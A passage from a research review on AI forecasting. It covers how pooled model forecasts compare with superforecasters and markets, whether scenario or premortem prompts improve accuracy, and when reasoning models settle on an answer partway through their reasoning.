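| Supervisor with searches | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the correction | 0.1076 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The difference between them and the full system is not statistically significant.

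The supervisor's searches seem to matter. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and reasoned about them scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. But Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 for the plain average with the correction applied, so it is unclear whether the supervisor helps once the forecasts have been corrected. Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests, and it did worse than averaging.

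On 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A mix of about one third AIA Forecaster and two thirds market price scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

### When averaging helps

For a single question with outcome y, the squared error of an average forecast is

(average − y)² = average of (forecast − y)² − average of (forecast − average)².

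The last term measures how much the forecasts differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this identity is exact. The average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, but it can easily score worse than the best of them. In the WorldAtlas example, the average forecast scored 0.57² = 0.32, a randomly chosen run would have scored about 0.36 on average, and the run that noticed the fixed images scored 0.08.

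Over many questions, the benefit depends on whether the forecasts miss in the same direction. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.4, so a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24. Each run misses the true chance by about 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. If the runs' misses have correlation ρ, averaging n runs leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of that 0.04. The table gives the expected Brier score of the average:

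| Number of runs | Independent misses (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 0.267 | 0.277 |
| 10 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.276 |
| Unlimited | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.276 |

Pooling ten runs removes nine tenths of the avoidable error if the runs' errors are independent, but less than a tenth if those errors have a correlation of 0.9.

The AIA Forecaster's results suggest that repeated runs of one system share most of their error. Averaging ten runs improved its score by 0.0042. Since ten runs capture nine tenths of the possible gain from averaging, an unlimited number would have improved the score by only about 0.0047, to 0.1135. The remaining 0.1135 is shared error, plus uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

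One possible remedy is to pool models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work. But it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcome. In the example above, this method would give a correlation of 0.24 / 0.28 = 0.86 even for two runs with completely independent misses. So the 0.77 correlation doesn't by itself show that the models misjudge the same things.

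Spiro's bias figures are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14 on average, so averaging their forecasts still gives a result that is about 0.11 too high.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of models to produce five forecasts per question, using 113 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but its forecasts differed more from the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best of 101 possible combinations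 on the same questions they used to score it, so the reported gains are probably too high.

Research on pooling language models' forecasts goes back to at least 2024, when Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions and couldn't distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 people. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) pooled 15 models, using 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the weighted forecast beat all the individual models and the simple averages. Testing on these later questions matters because large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small ones on the main set, where many questions had resolved before some models' cutoffs, but only 8.9% better on the 94 later questions.

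Adding weak forecasters can also make a pool worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, pools several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026,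 a few months later.

The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so a gap at least this large would be common if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, but the test could also miss a modest real difference. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and answered different questions from the newer AI systems. The benchmark adjusts for the difficulty of each question to account for this, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the comparison grows less reliable over time.

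In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts. It also complained that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgement. It suggested that AI systems might be copying the market prices in their prompts, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994.

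A reader of an earlier post, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, had made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared single models with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself an ensemble.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the suspicion that forecasters copy the market price by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the price each had seen. The comparison found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing better. On the Brier Index, Cassi scored 5.7 points more than copying would have earned, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 more. Copying therefore can't easily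 explain Cassi's high rank, but it remains uncertain how much either Cassi or the superforecasters add to the market price.

Metaculus avoids an outdated human baseline by having professionals and bots forecast the same new questions. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead over the bots. That lead was 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reported a lead of only 1.25 for spring 2026. The summer figure, published on 1 December, was 0.26, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. An AI won another Metaculus competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

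The best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-term yes-or-no questions. It is less clear how they compare with a team of superforecasters who can discuss the question, or how much they add where a good market exists. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. The company, which has an interest in the comparison, says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

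### What a pooled probability leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate probability for each event may not be enough to choose a plan. Suppose a manufacturer can order a part from supplier A or supplier B, and each has a 0.5 chance of failing to deliver. In one case, both ship through the same port, which may close, so they always fail together. In the other, they compete for a raw material and there is enough for only one of them, so exactly one always fails.

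| Outcome | Same port | Same raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only A fails | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B fails | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither fails | 0.5 | 0 |

The right forecast for each supplier is 0.5 in both cases, and its Brier score is always 0.25. Scoring the forecasts separately therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, however many runs go into each forecast.

The best plans differ, though. Say that having the part is worth 100, an order from either supplier costs 10, and buying the part from existing stock costs 30 and always works. The expected values are:

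| Plan | Same port | Same raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Order from one supplier | 40 | 40 |
| Order from both | 30 | 80 |
| Buy from stock | 70 | 70 |

The manufacturer should buy from stock if the suppliers share a port, and order from both if they share a raw material. A planner that has only the two separate forecasts might assume the failures are independent and value ordering from both at 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55. It would then always buy from stock, which is worth 10 less than ordering from both in the raw-material case.

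Pooling complete sets of branches can hide the problem in a different way. Suppose half the runs conclude that the suppliers share a port, and the other half that they share a raw material. Averaging the two columns of the first table gives each outcome a probability of 0.25. Independent failures would give the same probabilities, although none of the runs modeled the failures as independent.

If the manufacturer has to choose immediately and thinks both explanations equally likely, buying from stock is still the best choice, at 70. Finding out which explanation is right would raise the average to (70 + 80) / 2 = 75, so that information is worth up to 5. The averaged probabilities don't show that there is anything to find out. A supervisor like the AIA Forecaster's might notice the disagreement if it reads the runs' reasoning as well as their numbers.

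In this example, one more forecast would be enough: the probability that both suppliers fail. It is 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other, and together with the separate forecasts it determines the probabilities of all four outcomes. The manufacturer could instead ask for a conditional forecast, such as how likely B is to fail if A does. With ten yes-or-no events, however, there are 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes.

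AI systems have less of a track record on such questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. The institute is now testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, so they can observe outcomes that didn't occur the first time.

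## Whether writing out scenarios improves a forecast

A quicker and cheaper idea than searching, training or pooling is to ask a model to write out how an event might or might not happen before it gives a probability. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested two such prompts, along with 35 others, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*.

### Scenario prompts and premortems

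The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. With the control prompt, the model only had to give a probability. The scenario prompt added an instruction to imagine different scenarios in which the event does or does not occur, and to consider how they affect the prediction. The other prompt was based on the premortem, a planning exercise in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The model looked back from a year in the future, first on a world in which the event had happened and then on one in which it had not, and explained what had led to each.

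The table shows the change in Brier score from the control prompt, so negative numbers are improvements. The main analysis allows for differences between questions and between models, while the simpler one treats every forecast as independent.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Adjusted p | Simpler analysis | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | −0.007 | 0.774 | −0.012 | 0.113 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 0.774 | −0.013 | 0.089 |
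| Historical frequency first | −0.011 | 0.774 | −0.016 | 0.036 |
| Five candidate answers, then pick one | +0.033 | below 0.001 | +0.028 | 0.010 |

The p-values need adjusting because there were 37 prompts. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by luck even if none had any effect. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sets a stricter threshold that depends on a result's rank. In the simpler analysis, the premortem had the eighth-smallest p-value, 0.019, which was above its threshold of about 0.05 × 8/37 = 0.011.

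Neither scenario prompt therefore had a reliable effect. A gain of 0.008 would still be useful, since averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster gained only 0.0042. But 100 questions are too few to establish a gain that small, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.019 to +0.003 for the premortem.

The test also made it hard for scenarios to help. The models saw only the question, with no news to build a scenario from. One question asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, which leaves little to write a scenario about, especially a year ahead.

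A second study tried longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Combining the scenario and premortem prompts changed the score by +0.004 in the main analysis, which is indistinguishable from zero. Experienced human forecasters wrote another prompt, which asked the model to think of two or three related statements and give new odds for the event if each were true. It scored 0.023 worse than the control. All six models date from 2024, and much stronger ones may respond differently.

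The prompt that asked for five candidate answers worsened forecasts the most. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to propose and judge competing predictions at once. Picking one candidate at the end may also have hurt accuracy, because it discarded the other four instead of averaging all five.

### Reasons to expect a benefit

The usual argument for scenarios is that people overlook causes until they have to tell a story that includes them. Someone who predicts whether a bill will pass by counting only party votes may forget that the session could end before the vote. Language models could have the same problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises research in which asking a model for several candidate answers at once, or for a written distribution, reduced calibration error for some models and datasets.

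*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that randomly assigned human forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each type of training took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught forecasters to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability module taught them to start from similar past events and to average estimates from several sources.

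Scenario training improved forecasts, but slightly less than probability training did. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. But the scenario module also warned against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 1, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from imagining futures rather than from that warning.

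### How a longer description raises a probability

The warning addresses a well-known effect. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

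P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support. Describing an event in parts, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support.

Suppose "war" has a support of 2 and "peace" has 4. The judged probability of war is 2/6, or 33%. An analyst then splits war into two routes, a border clash that escalates and a planned invasion. Each route seems fairly plausible on its own, with a support of 1.5, so war now has a support of 3. The judged probability of war rises to 3/7, or 43%, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the two countries.

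If the analyst had forgotten about border clashes, 43% may be closer to the truth than 33%. But unpacking war raises its probability whether or not the analyst had forgotten anything. Unpacking peace into several routes has the opposite effect. If that raises the support for peace from 4 to 6, the probability of war falls back to 3/9, or 33%.

The scenario and premortem prompts barely moved the models' average forecast, perhaps because both asked about worlds with and without the event. The average probability of "yes" was 45.3% with the control prompt, 44.4% with the scenario prompt and 46.9% with the premortem. A prompt that asked only how a war might start would test unpacking more directly.

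Judging each branch separately causes a different problem. Suppose that when the analyst considers one route to war, they think of peace as the only alternative. Each of the two routes gets 1.5/5.5, or 27%. Peace, judged against war as a whole, gets 4/6, or 67%. The three probabilities add up to 121%.

### Tetlock's experts

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reports that when he gave political experts a scenario exercise, their probabilities added up to well over 100%. One exercise asked whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, then for many detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

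Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 at first, and to an average of 1.58 after they branched the possible futures into scenarios. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their probabilities added up to 2.09. Their willingness to take each story seriously, which normally helped them, seems to have inflated their probabilities here.

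Even after the probabilities were adjusted to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts differed from their original ones, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the exercises, which also covered Japan's economy, led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected.

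The inflated totals are a firmer result than the loss of accuracy, because a total of 1.58 is wrong whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy depends on what happened in two countries. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that made a break-up seem likelier was bound to score badly, but the same exercise might have appeared to improve accuracy if Quebec had left.

### Do language models make the same mistake?

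Some models give branches too much probability in total. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the model Jev and the open model Qwen3.8-27B on cases in which exactly one of three labels applies. Both gave "A or B" less probability than the sum of what they gave A and B separately, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. The study also found that probabilities for two complementary hypotheses came closer to adding up correctly (an error of 0.064) than probabilities for three (0.141), the pattern support theory describes in people.

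Even with only two possible outcomes, a model's probabilities may not add up to 100% if it judges each outcome in a separate prompt. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday situations to 16 models and asked for the probability of success and the probability of failure. On average, fourteen models gave totals between 104% and 117%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 95% and 92%. When the text stated the base rate, every model's total was exactly 100%, so the errors arose only when the models had to work out a probability.

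Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but their score can't show which of the two probabilities is too high. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% gets the same score as one that gives success 30% and failure 80%. The totals are still a useful measure of how inconsistent the two branches are.

Models less often made the related mistake of rating a detailed story as likelier than a vaguer one that includes it. For example, "the talks fail and fighting resumes" can't be more probable than "the talks fail". When Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on 50 such items, error rates ranged from 0% to 10%. The more likely danger is therefore in adding up many branches that each seem reasonable alone.

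### The effect of text already written

A written scenario also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can influence the model's probability even if it contains no new evidence. Smolin and Wilder measured this influence for ordinary reasoning. Before asking for probabilities, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each of three subjects (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments). They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each case and five probabilities after each piece, which gave 750 probabilities per model and subject.

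For a given case, about half of the variation in the model's probabilities came from which piece of reasoning it was continuing. All five pieces started from the same facts, so they differed because of chance in sampling. In a further test with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, the researchers predicted the model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better when the decisions and probabilities came after the same piece of reasoning.

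Averaging several samples can't remove variation that they share. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning, averaging five answers that continue the same reasoning leaves 60% of the variance, compared with 20% for five answers that each reason from scratch. In that case, a model that writes one long scenario and then gives five probabilities would get only half the variance reduction it would get by writing a new scenario for each probability.

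Smolin and Wilder used only two models for this experiment and didn't ask them for scenarios. The shared half of the variation may include good analysis as well as accidents of wording. The experiment also doesn't show at what point in the reasoning the model's answer settled.

### Preparation and accuracy

Scenarios can be worth writing even if they don't make the probability more accurate. Suppose the organiser of the outdoor event hasn't thought about rain and is about to book only the field. A scenario in which the field floods prompts the organiser to keep both bookings, which is worth 22 on average when the chance of rain is 40%. Even if the vivid story raises the organiser's estimate to 60%, keeping both bookings is still the right decision, because the fee is worth paying for any chance between 12.5% and about 83%.

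An inflated probability does harm when the true one is near the threshold for hedging. If the chance of rain is really 10% and the story raises the organiser's estimate to 20%, the organiser pays for a hedge that loses 2 on average. These losses could add up if the organiser imagines many dangers and pays to hedge against each. Schoenegger and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether scenario prompts help a model prepare.

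The obvious check for accuracy is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive branches, including an entry for anything the list leaves out, add up to 1. Consistency and accuracy tend to go together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found strong correlations between some consistency measures and Brier scores across forecasters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that training for consistent answers cut a forecaster's Brier score by roughly 9%, from 0.152 to about 0.138.

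How the forecaster corrects the total also matters, and *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) helps to explain why. This account of human error attributes inflated totals to random noise in memory. In a simple version, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each one with probability d. An outcome with true probability p then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2d)p + d. Noise raises small probabilities towards 0.5, so the total grows with the number of branches, but the average estimates for two complementary outcomes still add up to 1.

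Suppose d is 0.1 and there are four branches, one with a true probability of 0.70 and three with 0.10 each.

| | Main branch | Each other branch | Total | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.480 |
| Estimate | 0.66 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.501 |
| Estimate divided by 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.510 |
| Estimate minus 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.491 |

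The Brier scores here add up the squared errors over all four branches, and lower is better. The usual correction is to divide every estimate by the total, but here that makes the forecast worse because it takes the most from the branch that was already too low. Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each branch always improves the score when exactly one branch comes true, provided no probability falls below zero. The improvement is the square of the excess divided by the number of branches, which is 0.2²/4 = 0.01 here.

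Neither correction restores the accuracy lost by branching. If asked only whether the main branch would happen, the same person would have given an average probability of 0.66, which is closer to 0.70 than either corrected figure. Tetlock's foxes may have lost accuracy in a similar way. A forecaster can guard against this by writing a probability for the broad question before listing any scenarios, and changing it only if a scenario reveals a cause the first estimate missed.

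## When a model settles on one answer during its reasoning

Researchers can measure how far reasoning moves a language model's answer by cutting off the reasoning partway and making the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points locates the point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. This settling happens within a single sample, whereas RLVR narrows the answers a model gives across separate samples.

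### Interrupting a model in a maze

Okcu and colleagues used this method on gpt-oss-20b in their 9 × 9 text maze, which has a key and a locked door. At each turn, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the model holds the key. The model writes its reasoning, a median of 1,480 tokens, and then moves left, right, up or down.

The researchers cut the reasoning behind 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each, usually 20 tokens apart. At each cut, they added a fixed ending prompting an answer and recorded the model's probabilities for the four moves. If the most probable move at six successive cuts is right, up, right, up, up, up, the commitment comes at the fourth cut, where the final unbroken run of "up" begins.

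The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through, after switching its preferred move 6.0 times on average. In the 753 decisions where the text also stated a clear conclusion, the forced answer had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so someone who read only the reasoning would have learned of the decision quite late.

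A commitment can be identified only afterwards, because even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the preferred move would change again. Some early commitments may also reflect a default preference. With no reasoning, "right" had an average probability of 0.66 in the decisions where the model eventually went right, while "up" and "down" each averaged only 0.14 in the decisions where the model eventually chose them. Decisions to go right also settled earliest, 39% of the way through the reasoning, and decisions to go down settled latest, at 61%. When the model's default move is also its final one, the method records an early decision even if the reasoning contributed little.

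A model may spread its probabilities early in its reasoning because it hasn't yet worked out how to reach an answer, so the spread doesn't show that it is weighing alternatives.

### A settled action and a blurred belief

Okcu and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's activations to estimate its position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Together, the probes give a belief state over the maze's 142 possible states. The researchers applied them to the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and to the last three tokens of the reasoning.

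The average entropy of the belief state rose from 1.494 to 2.085 even as the action settled. If these figures use natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from about 4.5 equally likely states to about 8. In states they hadn't trained on, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it.

A person can reasonably commit to an action while still uncertain about what will happen. An organiser who has firmly decided to keep both bookings should still give rain a 40% chance. But the maze has no unknown event like Saturday's weather to hedge against. The prompt shows the full grid, including the model's position, so the uncertainty was only in the model.

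The model may still be tracking its position despite the higher entropy. A probe shows what a classifier can recover from particular activations, not whether the model uses that information. If a probe fails, the information may still be available elsewhere. For example, the last tokens before an answer may mainly represent the chosen move, while the model can still access the grid through attention, which lets it draw on earlier tokens.

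The researchers found contrary evidence when they asked the model directly about nearby walls, the key and the door at different stages of its reasoning. The entropy of its replies fell slightly after commitment, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, while their accuracy hardly changed (82.8% and 83.0%). Changes in these replies also explained few changes of plan. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six replies switched between correct and incorrect at the same time in only 14 of those cases.

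Readings of activations can also depend heavily on how researchers take them. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on 16 replies that recommended walking. The oracle was right in 2 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 when asked, with the same activations, whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

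### What the belief-action gap measures

Okcu and colleagues combine the decoded belief state with an estimate of how much the model values each state. The belief-action gap is

gap = maxₐ E[value of action a] − E[value of the action taken],

where E is the average over the belief state. In an example they constructed, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and the best single move, up, has 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. Choosing after learning the true position would bring 5.34 on average, which makes that knowledge worth another 1.39.

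The values were inferred by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds values that would make the model's observed moves sensible. In states left out of the fitting, these values predicted only 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. Guessing at random among four moves would get 25%.

Reasoning reduced the average gap between the model's moves and the best choice, but part of that reduction may come from better-fitting values rather than better use of the model's beliefs. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and values that fit the moves better also make those moves look closer to the best choice.

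### A sudden step or a gradual change?

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave models maths, logic and science problems and cut the reasoning off at the end of each sentence. With gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They conclude that models often settle on the final answer in one step, whereas Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual process.

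The two studies agree better on timing. In gpt-oss-20b, the decisive sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test, a range that includes the maze's 49%. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement about shape. If one decision jumps at 30% of the reasoning and another at 70%, their average rises slowly. But averaging can't explain six switches per decision. Scalena and colleagues also kept only problems where reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, which favours cases with a large jump.

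Timing varies between models too. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracked the whole answer distribution as 16 open models reasoned, and also found that the route to an answer differs between models and within the same model.

In some of the reasoning samples in Scalena and colleagues' study, the model made a confident guess and later dropped it. On the maths problems, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was more than twice as long in these cases (688 tokens against 306), and separate samples for the same problem tended to include the same guesses. So these models do consider alternatives, but the evidence shows them favouring one after another rather than keeping several open at once.

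A model often keeps writing hedges and checks after its answer has settled. To see whether this text matters, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on contest problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the answer settled, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they made the alterations afterward. They conclude that the later text has little or no effect, although altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers.

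For yes-or-no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the preference without cutting off the reply. At each token, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where each P is the probability that the model would continue with that answer. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability shared by the two answers. They counted the model as committed once it favoured its eventual answer by at least this much and didn't switch again before giving it.

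Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and gave its verdict on the last of five lines. Depending on the task, it settled on an answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before giving the verdict, which came roughly 37 to 54 tokens into the reply. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In the task with the 31-token average, the eight wrong answers that settled early had an average lead of only 19 tokens, so earlier settling wasn't a sign of error there. The tasks were simple, and the model always chose its most probable next token. Adjusting its activations shifted δ slightly but rarely changed the final answer.

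### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a simple account of how reasoning could make a model overconfident. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The model draws a first hypothesis at the start of its reasoning.
2. Every later token depends on that hypothesis, and tokens that support it become more likely as supporting text builds up.
3. The model's stated confidence rises with the share of the text that supports the hypothesis.
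4. The final answer is correct only if the first hypothesis was correct.

Suppose a model's first hypothesis is right for 60% of questions, and longer reasoning raises its average confidence from 70% to 95% without changing its answers. Accuracy stays at 60%, so overconfidence grows from 10 to 35 percentage points.

The switching in the maze contradicts the first and fourth assumptions. If the first hypothesis determined the outcome, the preferred move would never change, yet it changed six times on average. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models revise their answers midway, especially in long reasoning.

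The second assumption has more support. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. This drop alone doesn't establish lock-in, because a good reasoner would also change its answer less often as it solved more of the problem.

A text-swapping experiment by Okcu and colleagues is better evidence. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the prompt's grid 0.13 to 0.17. So the reasoning already in the text pulled the model towards an answer even when it described the wrong situation. A more realistic version of the model would let the hypothesis change several times before this pull takes over.

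### Does longer reasoning raise confidence without accuracy?

Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using four prompts that asked for progressively more reasoning. They report accuracy and overconfidence, which add up to the mean confidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 |
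| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 |

From the shortest reasoning to the longest, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3, so overconfidence halved. The model was almost certain from the start, so its confidence had little room to rise. Only the step from brief to step-by-step reasoning fits the lock-in account, with confidence rising by less than a point and accuracy falling by 8 points. With so few questions, that drop could easily be due to chance.

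Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable. A model that is unsure may be less likely to give a clear answer and a number, so the usable responses may overstate its confidence. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was tested only without reasoning, so its results can't show the effect of reasoning length.

The paper predicts that calibration first improves and then worsens as reasoning gets longer. Its reported calibration error instead rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with two or three sentences, then fell to 0.015 with the longest reasoning. But these figures can't be correct for the responses in the table. As the paper defines it, calibration error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and mean accuracy, which is at least 0.245 for these responses.

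### When settling early saves work

If a question is easy, a model loses little by settling at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from their activations. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start. In 215 of 522 replies from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy rose more gradually, along with the visible reasoning.

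On the general-knowledge questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

Stopping the reasoning early can produce errors on questions where the model would have changed its answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2, an older version of the programming language. Later in its reasoning, the model took into account that the question was about Python 3 and corrected itself. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 80% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

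### When it does harm

The car-wash question shows that an early mistake can survive long reasoning. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Even with extended reasoning and up to 4,096 tokens per reply, it recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled replies, depending on the system prompt. Reasoning did help a little, producing nine of the ten correct answers. The benefit seemed larger in an earlier run only because a 1,024-token limit cut off 31 replies before they reached an answer.

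Repeated sampling would make this wrong answer look reliable, because about 95% of the replies that chose an option agree on walking. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, call this pattern "committed failure" and contrast it with "persistent uncertainty", in which the model stays unsure and its samples disagree. They used the spread of the model's token probabilities to predict which answers would be wrong. They expected the spread in the early part of the reasoning to predict errors better than the spread across the whole text in committed failure, and worse in persistent uncertainty. This held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test. However, they tried six lengths for the early part, which gave it several chances to beat the whole text by luck.

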